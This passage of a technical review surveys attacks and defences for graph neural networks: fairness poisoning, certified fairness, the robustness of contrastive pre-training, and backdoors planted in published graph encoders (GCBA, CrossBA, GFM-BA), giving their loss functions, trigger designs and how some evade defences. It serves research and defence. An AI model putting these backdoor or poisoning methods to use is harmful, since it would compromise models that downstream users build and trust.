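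Deleting links of the suspicious kinds might remove some of the false links that Hussain and colleagues add, but G-FairAttack spreads its changes over all four kinds of link, almost evenly on Pokec_z. Zhang and colleagues consider EDITS a more promising defence because it rewires the graph after the attacker has finished. In an evasion test on Pokec_z, the fairness gap with EDITS stayed at 1.89 points under random changes, link injection and a gradient attack, but G-FairAttack raised it to 4.25. Stricter rewiring would remove more of the attacker's changes but would reduce accuracy.

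### Attacks with new accounts

All these attacks may need links between accounts that the attacker does not own. In G-FairAttack's threat model, the attacker hijacks inactive accounts. NIFA, by Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), injects new nodes instead.

In the four-number example above, an attacker can use a new node in place of a false link. If the attacker opens an account with a score of 1 and connects it to Eva, her average falls to (8 + 4 + 1) / 3, or about 4.3, and the model rejects her. Because the attacker chooses the account's features, they do not need to find a real person in the other group with a low score. One account could do the same to ten people in Eva's position, provided that they accept the connection or the site does not require their approval.

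### A certificate for the gap itself

FairGNN and NIFTY reduce bias on a clean graph but offer no guarantee on an altered one. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes ELEGANT, which guarantees a limit on the gap across a whole set of people, something GraphPAR's certificate cannot do. The guarantee covers an attacker who knows everything about a trained model and alters the links and features of certain vulnerable people at prediction time. It does not cover poisoning, so it does not apply to most of the attacks above.

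ELEGANT reduces the gap to a yes-or-no question of whether it is below a threshold η. It answers this question with randomized smoothing, the noise-and-vote method behind GraphPAR's certificate. It makes 200 copies of the graph, randomly flipping the vulnerable people's possible links in each, then tries 150 noisy versions of their features on each copy and takes a majority vote at both stages. If the majorities are large enough, no attack within a certain number of edge flips and a certain amount of feature change can turn a yes into a no. The method works with any trained graph network without retraining.

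Dong and colleagues drew random test sets from each graph and counted how many received a certificate. With ΔSP as the measure, between 89.5% and 99.3% did, across three kinds of network on German, Credit and Recidivism (a graph of US defendants released on bail). These high rates depend on the threshold, which was 25% above the unprotected network's own gap. On German, the GCN had a gap of 37.4 points, so a certificate guarantees only that the gap will stay below about 47.

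The certificates also cover very few edge flips. On Credit, with 1% of people vulnerable, some test sets were certified against more than four flips at the noisiest setting, but none against more than eight. G-FairAttack flipped about 2,000 edges on its version of that graph. Even this limited protection requires heavy noise. At the mildest setting in the certification test, each possible link of a vulnerable person flips with a probability of 10%. On a graph of 30,000 people, that gives each vulnerable person about 3,000 random neighbours, whereas the average person in the version of Credit used for that test has 96 real ones.

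The statistical confidence was 70%, far below the usual 95% or more. Dong and colleagues chose this level partly to limit computation, since each certificate already takes 30,000 predictions. Certification took about 4 to 10 times as long as training the network and running it once. On Credit with a GCN, the time rose from 41 to 214 seconds. Accuracy ranged from 2.6 points lower to 3.7 points higher than without protection.

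ELEGANT also reduced ΔSP in all nine combinations, partly because it computes many noisy sets of predictions and returns the fairest. For the GCN on German, ΔSP fell from 37.4 to 3.5 points. Dong and colleagues attacked FairGNN, which has no certificate, on the same dataset. Its ΔEO was 6.0 points after one edge flip and a small change to the features, and 23.8 points after eight flips and a very large change to the features.

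### What would carry over to a poisoned pre-training graph

The link-injection, FATE and G-FairAttack experiments attacked networks trained on labels for a single task, and ELEGANT protected networks trained the same way. An attacker who plants false links where a developer will collect pre-training data faces a different problem.

If the developer later uses the encoder on the same graph, message passing will still average across the false links, regardless of the loss used to train the weights. In the example, Eva's average falls even without training, so this part of the attack should work on a pre-trained encoder. The random edge-dropping in some contrastive methods is unlikely to prevent this, because it removes genuine and false links at the same rate. Hussain and colleagues tried random edge-dropping as a defence and saw no significant benefit.

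If a user applies the encoder to a clean graph, the false links are no longer in the input and can do harm only through their effect on the weights. None of these experiments measures that effect separately. A researcher could measure it by training a victim model on a poisoned graph and testing it on a clean one.

Choosing the links is also harder, because the attacker may not know the later task. For example, an attacker might add false links between people in group B who repay loans and people in group A who don't. If the encoder is then used to predict something unrelated to repayment, and half of each group is positive, about half of the links will join people with the same label. The other half will be split evenly between links that favour group A and links that favour group B, so their effects cancel out on average. The attack would work best on a family of related tasks, such as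 several kinds of credit decision.

The two-level method can work without task labels if the attacker replaces the inner loss with the pre-training loss. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients to attack models that predict links, the same task used in edge-prediction pre-training, but it targets accuracy rather than fairness. The 2019 Metattack paper mentions earlier work that poisoned node vectors learned without labels. For the outer level, the attacker could maximise the distance between the two groups' average vectors, although the later classifier might not use that difference.

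*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) found that meta-gradient attacks concentrate on edges near labelled training nodes and miss useful ones elsewhere. An attack on a pre-training loss might not have this bias, because that loss covers the whole graph. If so, defenders could no longer use closeness to labelled nodes as a clue to which edges were changed.

ELEGANT makes no assumption about how a network was trained, so it could in principle protect a pre-trained encoder and its classifier, but only against changes made at prediction time. An adapter such as GraphPAR might undo some of the harm from a poisoned encoder if the added bias lies along the direction the adapter corrects, but GraphPAR's published tests used clean graphs. An attacker who can tamper with the released weights could more directly insert a backdoor, without needing to influence the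 training graph.

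## Does self-supervised pre-training make a graph model harder to attack?

An attacker who can't influence how an encoder is trained can still alter the graph that a user later feeds into it. Contrastive pre-training might protect against this because it trains the encoder to give similar vectors to a graph and an altered copy of it, and an attacked graph is also an altered copy. Contrastive training has made image models more robust, and Yuning You and colleagues reported a similar benefit for GraphCL on artificial graphs.

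Results from tests on real graphs seem to conflict. *Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Jovanović, Faber and colleagues, 2021) and *Learning Robust Representation through Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) both reported that their pre-trained encoders withstood attacks better than an ordinary GCN. But *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (Guerranti, Yi and colleagues, 2023) found that when the task was to classify whole graphs, each of three contrastive methods lost more of its accuracy under attack, on average, than a GCN did. Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in which altered copies of the graphs the encoder trained on and how well the attack fitted the encoder.

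### Pre-training on harmful edits

GROC, the method of Jovanović and colleagues, keeps the usual contrastive loss but replaces random edge changes with harmful ones. At each step it masks some features at random, runs the encoder once, and computes how a small change in each edge would affect the loss. It then makes the edge deletions and insertions that would raise the loss most, and trains the encoder on the result. Checking every absent edge would take too long, so GROC works on ten nodes at a time and considers adding edges only from each node to the neighborhoods of the other nine.

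The researchers tested it against an evasion attack using Nettack, which edits the links and features around one chosen node to make a model misclassify it. Nettack selected the edits using a separate two-layer GCN. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora, with the full test set in the first column and 40 attacked nodes in the others.

| Method | No attack | 1 edit | 3 edits | 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
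| GCN, trained on labels | 81.5 | 66.0 | 39.5 | 26.0 |
| GRACE, random deletions | 81.6 | 63.0 | 40.0 | 23.5 |
| GRACE, harmful deletions | 82.4 | 65.5 | 41.0 | 27.5 |
| GROC, harmful deletions and insertions | 77.0 | 69.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 |

GROC clearly did best under attack on Cora, but it lost more than four points of clean accuracy and took about ten times as long to train. Its advantage was smaller on the other four graphs, where it led GRACE by at most 3.5 points at five edits and trailed by half a point on Citeseer. With 40 attacked nodes, each node accounts for 2.5 points. Jovanović and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and give no standard deviations.

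GraphACL, the 2022 method, adds an adversarial view of the graph to DGI. It uses Metattack's meta-gradients to find edge changes that raise the loss, then trains the node vectors of the clean graph to fit the summary vector of the altered graph, and the node vectors of the altered graph to fit the summary vector of the clean one. With one Nettack edit on Cora, GraphACL was 67.5% accurate on the attacked nodes, DGI 62.0% and a GCN 51.5%. With four edits, the three were almost level, at 29.0%, 27.5% and 26.0%. The order was the same when Nettack was used as a poisoning attack, with accuracies of 64.5%, 62.5% and 47.5% after one edit.

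With one evasion edit, GraphACL leads DGI by about 1.8 standard errors, which is within the noise for five runs. DGI's lead over the GCN is larger than the noise, but Guo and colleagues took the GCN's results from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up may have contributed. If DGI's lead over the GCN is real, most of the protection came from plain DGI, and the harmful views added little.

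Neither method was tested against an adaptive attack. Nettack had no access to GROC's encoder, and the GraphACL paper does not report adapting either of the attacks it used to the defence.

### An attack fitted to the encoder

Guerranti and colleagues wanted a common test that would be harder to pass by accident. They train an encoder with its own contrastive loss, freeze it and train a linear classifier on its vectors, then attack the two together with full knowledge of the weights. The attack uses the gradient of the classification error, traced back through the classifier and the encoder, to find edge changes that hurt this particular encoder. It may add or remove up to 5% of the edges. All the experiments use evasion attacks, although the protocol could also be used for poisoning.

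The most damaging attack was usually PR-BCD. It treats each possible edge as a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts a random block of these numbers. It then keeps the useful ones and replaces the rest with new candidates, before converting the result into whole edges. Working on a block at a time saves a lot of memory, which matters for large graphs. The largest in the test has 169,343 papers and more than 14 billion possible edges.

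The next table shows each model's relative accuracy loss, in per cent, under the attack that damaged it most, averaged over 15 runs. In the first three columns the models classify whole graphs (proteins in PROTEINS and DD, small molecules in NCI1), and in the last three they classify nodes. GIN is a graph network that sums neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. InfoGraph applies an idea like DGI's to whole graphs, and AD-GCL learns which edges to delete so that the altered view shares as little as possible with the original.

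| Model | PROTEINS | NCI1 | DD | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, trained on labels | 8.0 | 54.6 | 87.6 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| GIN, trained on labels | 30.2 | 49.2 | 74.5 | – | – | – |
| GraphCL | 38.9 | 55.9 | 75.3 | 24.0 | 21.9 | 27.3 |
| InfoGraph | 50.8 | 78.1 | 68.9 | – | – | – |
| AD-GCL | 64.3 | 80.0 | 61.7 | – | – | – |
| DGI | – | – | – | 9.1 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
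| GCA | – | – | – | 22.1 | 27.5 | 27.8 |

Averaged over the three graph classification datasets, the share of accuracy lost was about 7 points larger for GraphCL than for the GCN, 16 points larger for InfoGraph and 19 points larger for AD-GCL. The finding that every contrastive method lowered robustness is based on these averages. But most of the difference comes from PROTEINS, where the GCN lost unusually little. Averaged over only NCI1 and DD, the GCN lost 71% of its accuracy, GraphCL 66%, AD-GCL 71% and InfoGraph 74%. On DD, all three contrastive methods did better than the GCN.

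GIN is a better baseline for InfoGraph, which is built on it, and for GraphCL, whose encoder in these tests had the same depth and width as the GIN. GraphCL lost slightly more than GIN on all three datasets, by 9, 7 and 1 points, so this comparison shows no sign that pre-training protected it.

In attacks on whole graphs, the attacker chooses separate edits for each graph, which is how a GCN's accuracy can fall to 8.6% on DD, a two-class task where guessing would give about 50%. For a typical NCI1 molecule of 27 atoms, the budget is at most three bonds. Even so few changes can alter a molecule's true label, so these very large losses may include some correct predictions counted as errors.

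In the node results, GraphCL and GCA lost about as much as the GCN, but DGI lost far less on all three graphs. Guerranti and colleagues suggest this is because DGI learns to tell the real graph from a corrupted one, whereas most contrastive methods learn to treat altered views as the same. Encoder size doesn't explain the difference on Cora, where DGI lost 9% and GraphCL lost 24% even though both used a single layer of 512 units.

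DGI's advantage could still shrink under a better attack. A gradient attack finds damaging edits but not necessarily the worst ones, so the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack. Under the same protocol on OGB-arXiv, a larger citation graph, DGI lost 11%. The paper's figures for the other models conflict. In one table the GCN lost 83% and GraphCL 73%, while in another the GCN lost 27% and GraphCL 42%. GraphCL is therefore more robust than the GCN in the first table and less robust in the second.

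### Why the answers differ

Training an encoder on random changes to a graph does little to prepare it for changes an attacker chooses. Suppose a paper and its two neighbours all score 10, and a model accepts any paper if the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores is above 5. Deleting links at random leaves the average at 10, so an encoder trained on such deletions has nothing to correct. But if an attacker adds false links to four papers that score 0, the average falls to 30/7, or about 4.3, and the model rejects the paper. GraphCL also adds edges during training, but it adds them at random, so several harmful ones will rarely land on the same node.

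Training on harmful deletions is not enough. On Cora, GRACE with harmful deletions was at most four points better than ordinary GRACE, and most of GROC's gain came after it added insertions. Jovanović and colleagues examined Nettack's edits and found that it relies heavily on insertion, which helps explain why deletions alone are not enough. AD-GCL, which only deletes edges, had the largest loss of any model on PROTEINS and NCI1.

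The other difference is which model the attack was designed against. Edits that Nettack chooses using a GCN work well against a GCN, but an encoder with different weights may have different weak points. Such a test favours the pre-trained model even if an attack designed against that model could do just as much damage. In the GROC experiments, ordinary GRACE beat the GCN by 1.6 to 8 points at five edits on four of the five graphs, which might be because the attack was poorly suited to GRACE's encoder.

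DGI's results on Cora give a rough idea of how much more damage an attack does when it is fitted to the encoder. In the GraphACL experiments, Metattack changed 20% of the edges and lowered DGI's accuracy from 75.2% to 71.5%. PR-BCD, which was fitted to the encoder, changed only 5% and lowered it from 83.2% to 75.7%. That is about twice the drop in points with a quarter of the edits, though the set-ups were not identical. Randomly flipping 5% of the edges lowered DGI's accuracy by only 0.6 points.

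The assumption that an attacker knows all the weights is strong for a company's private model but less so for a reused public encoder, which the attacker can download too. Only the classifier would remain secret, and an attacker with similar labelled data could train a substitute.

The evidence doesn't support treating ordinary contrastive pre-training as a defence. DGI may be an exception for node classification, since it did better than a GCN under both attacks borrowed from another model and attacks fitted to the model itself. Pre-training on harmful edits, as GROC and GraphACL do, looks promising, but Guerranti and colleagues attacked neither method, so the gains may not hold under a fitted attack.

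### A prompt trained against an attacker

GROC and GraphACL have to change the pre-training, which someone who downloads an encoder cannot do. Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, leave the encoder frozen and put the defence into the prompt. Their method, Adversarial Graph Prompting (AGP), adds a vector to every node at each layer of the encoder. A small network computes that vector from the node's current one. The method trains 2.6% as many weights as full fine-tuning. Its objective is

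$$\min_{P}\ \max_{E_x,\,E_a}\ \mathcal{L}\big(G(X + E_x,\ A + E_a;\ \Theta^*,\ P),\ Y\big)$$

Here P is the set of prompts, $\Theta^*$ is the encoder's frozen weights and Y is the task labels. The attacker changes the features by $E_x$ and the edges by $E_a$. Each feature can change by at most ε, and the number of changed edges can be at most a fraction r of the number of existing edges.

Training alternates between attacking the graph and defending against the attack. With the prompts fixed, JointPGD takes several gradient steps to increase the loss, changing features and edges together and cutting back any change that exceeds the budget. AGP then holds those changes fixed and updates the prompts and classifier to reduce error on both the attacked and clean graphs, with a penalty for differences between the two sets of predictions.

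The main experiment tested a GIN encoder, pre-trained on two million molecules, on seven datasets of molecular properties such as toxicity. The score is ROC-AUC, the percent chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The attacker could shift each feature by up to 0.8 and change up to 40% of the edges. The table gives averages over the datasets. AdapterGNN is the adapter described earlier, and GPF is the single shared prompt vector, also described earlier. The clean score for AGP is for the version trained against both feature and edge changes.

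| Adaptation method | Clean | Edges attacked | Edges and features attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 71.9 | 64.4 | 57.4 |
| GPF | 71.4 | 64.4 | 53.6 |
| AdapterGNN | 72.2 | 65.1 | 58.5 |
| AGP | 73.3 | 72.4 | 68.9 |

AGP lost about four points under the combined attack, while AdapterGNN, the best of the five rivals, lost nearly 14. The gain comes from the adversarial training, not the design of the prompt. On BACE, one of the seven datasets, the same prompt network scored 54.5 under attack when trained only on clean graphs and 78.1 with the full objective. None of the rivals used adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show whether it works better on a prompt than on an adapter or the whole encoder.

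Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on two datasets with encoders from four other pre-training methods, including edge prediction and feature masking. The ordinary adaptation methods were highly vulnerable with all four. This extends the doubts about contrastive pre-training to predictive pre-training, at least for molecules.

AGP's test only partly covers adaptive attackers. The test-time attacks come from PGD, the same family of gradient methods that AGP trains against, and the test includes no attack designed specifically to defeat AGP. PGD also appears to be weak against this type of encoder. When Guerranti and colleagues used it to change edges against a GIN, it did less damage than random edge flips on all three datasets. On NCI1, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 71.6% under PGD, 54.5% under random flips, and 38.7% under PR-BCD. The test may therefore overstate AGP's resistance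 to edge attacks, and PR-BCD would be a natural next attack to try.

The paper also proves that, for any given changes to the edges and features, some set of node prompts would cancel them exactly. But computing these prompts with the paper's formula requires knowing the changes, which a user does not know at prediction time. The proof also does not show that training will find such prompts, so it is not a robustness certificate.

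### Text descriptions of a node's surroundings

In *SA2GFM*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to make a graph foundation model robust from pre-training onwards. They start from the premise that a few false links change a node's immediate neighbours more easily than its larger community. The model sorts each graph's nodes into nested clusters, called an encoding tree, and writes a short text for each node that gives the number of clusters, the node's own cluster and some of that cluster's other members. BERT, a language model, turns the text into a vector, and the model joins this to the node's ordinary features.

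The added text could also bring in irrelevant detail, so the pre-training filters it through an information bottleneck:

$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Z; Z^{+}) + \beta\, I(Z; X')$$

I(·;·) is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), Z is a node's vector, $Z^{+}$ is the vector of a nearby related node, and X′ is the input with the text added. The first term rewards vectors that agree with those of related nodes, and the second penalises keeping anything else from the input. Neither quantity can be computed exactly, so training replaces the first with a contrastive loss and the second with a penalty that pulls each vector's distribution towards a standard bell curve.

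The model has two further protections during adaptation. It trains a separate encoder on each source graph and learns how much weight to give each one, but can rely on a small network trained only on the target graph if none of them fits. It also adjusts links within clusters and weakens doubtful links between them.

Shi and colleagues gave each model five labelled examples per class on seven graphs and averaged the results over 20 runs. With 40% of the edges deleted at random, SA2GFM was 60.2% accurate on PubMed, compared with 58.4% for MDGFM, an earlier foundation model designed for robustness, and 40.9% for a GCN. Under a Nettack evasion attack with three edits per node, SA2GFM was 55.1% accurate on the arXiv citation graph, compared with 50.8% for MDGFM and 36.6% for the GCN. When the attack instead poisoned the labelled examples before adaptation, SA2GFM reached 53.0% on that graph and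 MDGFM 50.4%.

SA2GFM's lead over MDGFM is less secure than the paper suggests. Under the three-edit evasion attack, SA2GFM ranked first on four of the seven graphs, but only its lead on arXiv was clearly larger than the noise. On Cora, its accuracy fell by 3.3 points between one edit and three, while MDGFM's fell by 2.3, so SA2GFM led there because it was already more accurate at one edit, not because it declined more slowly. Some of the figures are also hard to believe. On PubMed, the accuracy of another foundation model, MDGPT, rose from 49.8% with one edit to 62.2% with three. SA2GFM's own result under feature noise on that graph is given as 60.0% in one place and 68.8% in another.

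SA2GFM was not tested against an adaptive attacker. Nettack chose its edits using a separate graph attention network and did not use SA2GFM's clusters, texts or choice of encoders. An attacker who knew the design could look for edits that move a node into the wrong cluster, which would corrupt its text as well as its neighbourhood.

The same experiment includes newer results for plain encoders. Under three Nettack edits, DGI was more accurate than the GCN on all seven graphs, by 0.1 to 12.3 points, and GraphCL was more accurate on six. But the models had only five labels per class, so pre-training would probably have helped even without an attack, and the edits were again made to attack a different model.

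### Wrong labels without an attacker

Wrong labels can also harm adaptation, even when the graph is intact. Zhao, Shi and Dong (2026), in *Towards Robust Adaptation of Graph Foundation Models under Label Noise*, adapted a foundation model to Cora with 140 training labels. With clean labels, full fine-tuning reached 81.0% accuracy, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, reached 80.5%. After the researchers changed half the labels to random other classes, full fine-tuning fell to 48.8% and LoRA to 52.6%. Training fewer weights seems to limit how much the model memorises wrong labels.

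The paper's own method, PACT, uses a LoRA model to guide a fully fine-tuned one, and corrects doubtful labels by comparing each node with typical members of each class. PACT reached 55.3% on Cora, where its lead over LoRA was within the noise, but its lead on Citeseer was much larger (48.2% against 30.9%).

This test uses random label errors, so it does not include an adaptive attacker. Someone who could choose which labels to corrupt would probably do more harm. The closest experiment uses noise that always mislabels a given class as the same other class. With 40% of Cora's labels changed this way, LoRA had no advantage over full fine-tuning (45.6% against 47.9%), and PACT also reached only 47.9%.

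## Backdoors planted in a released encoder: CrossBA and GFM-BA

The robustness tests above assumed that whoever trained the encoder was honest, but users who download one can rarely check this. Most organisations lack the data and computing power for pre-training, so they build on a published encoder. If its publisher has planted a backdoor, any model built on it can inherit the backdoor, even when the user's data and training are clean. A shared prompt can also hide a backdoor, but an encoder may be used for many more tasks.

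In this supply chain, the attacker has full control over the encoder but almost none over the task. Suppose the attacker publishes an encoder that turns each account into two numbers and maps every account with the trigger to (5, 0). A bank later trains a classifier on these numbers to separate fraudulent accounts from honest ones. The classifier might label (5, 0) honest, as the attacker hopes, or fraudulent, which would get the attacker's accounts blocked.

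Backdoors designed for ordinary supervised training don't solve this problem. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) tested existing backdoors built with a GCN trained on labels, and found that they failed on PubMed when the victim model was trained in a different way.

### GCBA needs examples of the target class

*Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCBA, the first backdoor attack on contrastively pre-trained graph encoders. Its trigger is one new node linked to the node the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker must know the later task's classes and have at least a few nodes from the target class. In a citation network, for example, the attacker could collect some security papers by hand.

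GCBA comes in three versions. In the crafting version, the attacker starts from a clean encoder f and adjusts its weights to produce a tampered encoder f′, minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sim}(f'(v \oplus \delta),\, f'(u))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sim}(f'(w),\, f(w))\big]$$

Here v ⊕ δ is a node with the trigger attached, u is a node from the target class and w is a clean node. The first term pulls triggered nodes towards the target class. The second keeps clean nodes close to where the original encoder put them, so that the user doesn't notice the backdoor.

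In the poisoning version, the attacker changes only the training data, attaching triggers to a tenth of the nodes in the target class and then publishing the graph. Contrastive training drops edges at random to make two views of the graph, so the edge connecting a trigger to its node sometimes survives in only one view. The loss then pulls the node with the trigger towards the same node without it, which is a genuine member of the target class. The attack succeeded on 81.2% of nodes when the researchers made the edge survive in only one view every time, and on 100% when it survived in both. The trigger's mere presence beside members of the class was therefore at least as effective as the mismatch between views.

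In the "natural backdoor" version, the attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and only searches for trigger features that make it place a node near the target class. Zhang and colleagues designed this version for cases where the provider checks files for tampering, for example with a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file).

On Cora, with an encoder pre-trained by GRACE, the success rates were 96.2% for poisoning, 96.3% for crafting and 98.5% for the natural version. Crafting lowered clean accuracy by 8.8 points, which a user who knew the expected accuracy would notice, while poisoning lowered it by only 0.2. But the natural version needs a conspicuous trigger. It may change up to 15% of the trigger node's features, or about 215 of Cora's 1,433 keywords, while a typical Cora paper has about 18 keywords.

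Zhang and colleagues also report a flipping rate, which leaves out nodes that the model would have put in the target class anyway. On DBLP, a citation graph, a simple baseline attack had a success rate of 88.2% but a flipping rate of zero. The papers on CrossBA and GFM-BA give no flipping rates. The omission matters little when the success rate is 100%, since every node then ends up in the target class, but it makes intermediate success rates harder to interpret.

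### CrossBA sends every triggered graph to one point

*Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced CrossBA, which removed the need for target-class examples. The attacker controls pre-training but knows nothing about the user's data, labels or prompting method. The trigger is a graph Δ of three nodes with learned features, all linked to one another. One of these nodes also links to a node in the victim's graph.

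Instead of aiming at a class, CrossBA makes every graph that contains the trigger produce nearly the same vector as the trigger does by itself. The backdoor part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bdk}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D}\text{sim}\big(E_b(G \oplus \Delta),\, E_b(\Delta)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D}\text{sim}\big(E_b(G \oplus \Delta),\, E_b(G)\big)$$

where $E_b$ is the backdoored encoder and D is the set of pre-training graphs. Minimising it draws triggered graphs towards the trigger's vector and away from their own clean vectors. The full objective adds three terms. One is an ordinary contrastive loss, one keeps clean graphs close to where a clean encoder would put them, and one makes the trigger's features resemble those of the node it attaches to.

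The attacker first trains a clean encoder and copies it. In each round, the attacker freezes the copy and improves the trigger's features, then freezes the trigger and adjusts the copy's weights. The target is always the vector of an actual small graph, so it stays within the range of normal outputs. A freely chosen target could lie far outside that range, where a user might spot it.

Lyu and colleagues tested CrossBA on a graph attention network and a graph transformer (a network built on the attention mechanism used in language models), with three prompting methods. ProG attaches a small trainable graph to the input. ProG-Meta adds training on many small tasks so that the prompt adapts quickly, and GraphPrompt trains a vector that reweights the encoder's outputs. The table gives the worst result for each kind of transfer.

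| What differs between pre-training and use | Combinations tested | Lowest success rate | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of data, within one graph | 36 | 90% | 4 points |
| The classes, within one graph | 36 | 94% | 5 points |
| The dataset (such as Cora, then CiteSeer) | 24 | 93% | 6 points |
| The domain (Amazon products, then citations) | 24 | 99% | 4 points |
| The task (classifying proteins, then papers) | 12 | 87% | 1 point |

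The attack's success rate was at least 95% in 124 of the 132 combinations. Distance between domains evidently didn't hinder the attack, because the lowest success rate for transfer from products to papers was higher than the lowest for any other transfer. The encoders were pre-trained with either contrastive learning or edge prediction, so the attack doesn't depend on one particular method.

A success rate of 100% here means that every triggered input is assigned to the same class, whichever one the user's classifier gives to the trigger's vector. This is enough to sabotage a model, but a fraudster needs the specific label "honest", which a high success rate doesn't guarantee.

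The accuracy figures are also questionable. After transfer from proteins to CiteSeer with ProG-Meta, the backdoored graph attention network was 90% accurate, 26 percentage points more accurate than the clean one. A backdoor shouldn't improve a model that much, so the clean result is probably unreliable. The tables don't give standard deviations, so we can't tell how much the results vary.

The trigger would also be hard to build in practice. Lyu and colleagues compress every node's features to 100 numbers before passing them to the encoder, and the trigger is made of these compressed features. A real attacker would have to create a product or paper whose features compress to the right values. GCBA's trigger is closer to something an attacker could build, because the attacker only adds or removes keywords.

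The paper also derives an upper bound on the backdoor loss in the user's task. It argues that a prompt lowers this bound by making the user's graphs more like the pre-training graphs, so the same prompt that transfers useful knowledge also transfers the backdoor. But the bound is so loose that lowering it doesn't imply a lower loss. For graphs of 20 nodes, with the constants for the encoder and the features set to 1, two of its terms alone add up to at least 36, while the loss can't exceed about 1.05 at the usual setting of λ. The experiments are better evidence that prompts fail to remove the backdoor, and the number of prompt nodes made little difference in them.

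The CrossBA paper tested the attack against PruneG, a defence that cuts links between nodes with dissimilar features and discards the smaller piece. CrossBA still succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and more than 90% across domains. The term that makes the trigger resemble its neighbour helps the attack survive this defence. In the cross-task test with GraphPrompt and PruneG, removing that term lowered the success rate from 90% to below 20%, and so did removing either of two other components.

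### GFM-BA offers a choice of target vectors

*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced GFM-BA, which lets the attacker aim for a particular class. The attacker prepares 500 target points instead of one, and later picks one that the user's classifier assigns to that class. In the bank example, an attacker with targets at (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5) would probably find at least one on the honest side of the boundary.

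The targets should be spread widely enough to reach every class in a task the attacker has never seen. GFM-BA chooses them from the vectors that the encoder gives to its pre-training nodes, using farthest point sampling, which starts from any vector and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen. Suppose 80 of 100 vectors lie near 0 on a line, 15 near 10 and 5 near 30. Three vectors picked at random would include one from the smallest group only about 14% of the time. Farthest point sampling that starts near 0 would pick a vector near 30 next and then one near 10, covering all three groups.

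Luo and colleagues prove that, if each class is densest at its centre, moving the centres further apart makes this sampling more likely to cover more classes. The proof applies to classes that are visible in the sampled vectors, so it doesn't guarantee that a later task's classes will match the groups in the pre-training data. The procedure also tends to pick outliers that belong to no group.

The trigger is again three linked nodes, which here share the same features, but a small network called the trigger generator computes those features afresh for each victim. From the features $x_i$ of victim node i and a target vector $e_j$, it produces

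$$x^{\text{tri}}_{ij} = \text{MLP}\big([x_i \,\|\, e_j]\big)$$

where ‖ joins the two rows end to end. Two losses based on cosine similarity train the generator:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eff}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sim}(\phi(G \text{ with the trigger at } i),\, e_j)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ste}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sim}(x_i,\, x^{\text{tri}}_{ij})\big]$$

Here φ is the encoder, whose weights stay frozen. The first loss falls as the victim's vector turns towards the target. The second falls as the trigger nodes come to resemble the victim, which makes them harder to detect. But cosine similarity compares only directions, so a trigger with features (30, 40) counts as identical to a victim with features (3, 4), even though its features are ten times larger and would dominate an average. A defender should also compare the size of the features.

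A three-node trigger is a sizable share of the encoder's input, because the encoder processes only a small subgraph around each victim. Luo and colleagues train on subgraphs of 15 to 30 nodes, so the trigger makes up between 9% and 17% of that input.

### Anchoring against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the encoder changes its weights and may break the link between a trigger and its target. In a preliminary test, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained GCN on Cora and found that most weights barely changed, while a few changed considerably. They therefore look for triggers that don't depend on the weights most likely to change.

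To estimate which weights those are without the user's data, they blend pairs of pre-training graphs into artificial ones and calculate how much each weight matters to the pre-training loss on the blends. They then make five copies of the encoder, adding random noise to the most sensitive 20% of weights, and measure $\mathcal{L}_{\text{eff}}$ on each copy. The persistence loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{per}} = \text{Var}\big(\{\mathcal{L}^{(1)}_{\text{eff}}, \dots, \mathcal{L}^{(5)}_{\text{eff}}\}\big) + \text{Mean}\big(\{\mathcal{L}^{(1)}_{\text{eff}}, \dots, \mathcal{L}^{(5)}_{\text{eff}}\}\big)$$

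Suppose a trigger scores −0.9 on all five copies, where −1 is a perfect match with the target, giving a persistence loss of −0.9. Another trigger scores −1 on four copies but −0.2 on the fifth. Its mean of −0.84 and variance of about 0.10 add up to a loss of about −0.74. The consistent trigger has the lower loss, so training favors it even though the other matches the target better on four of the five copies. The paper calls this "anchoring" the backdoor to stable weights, but the procedure only changes which triggers the generator learns to produce, not the weights of the released encoder.

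The full training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{eff}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{ste}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{per}}$, with α and β both set to 0.1.

### Results on three foundation models

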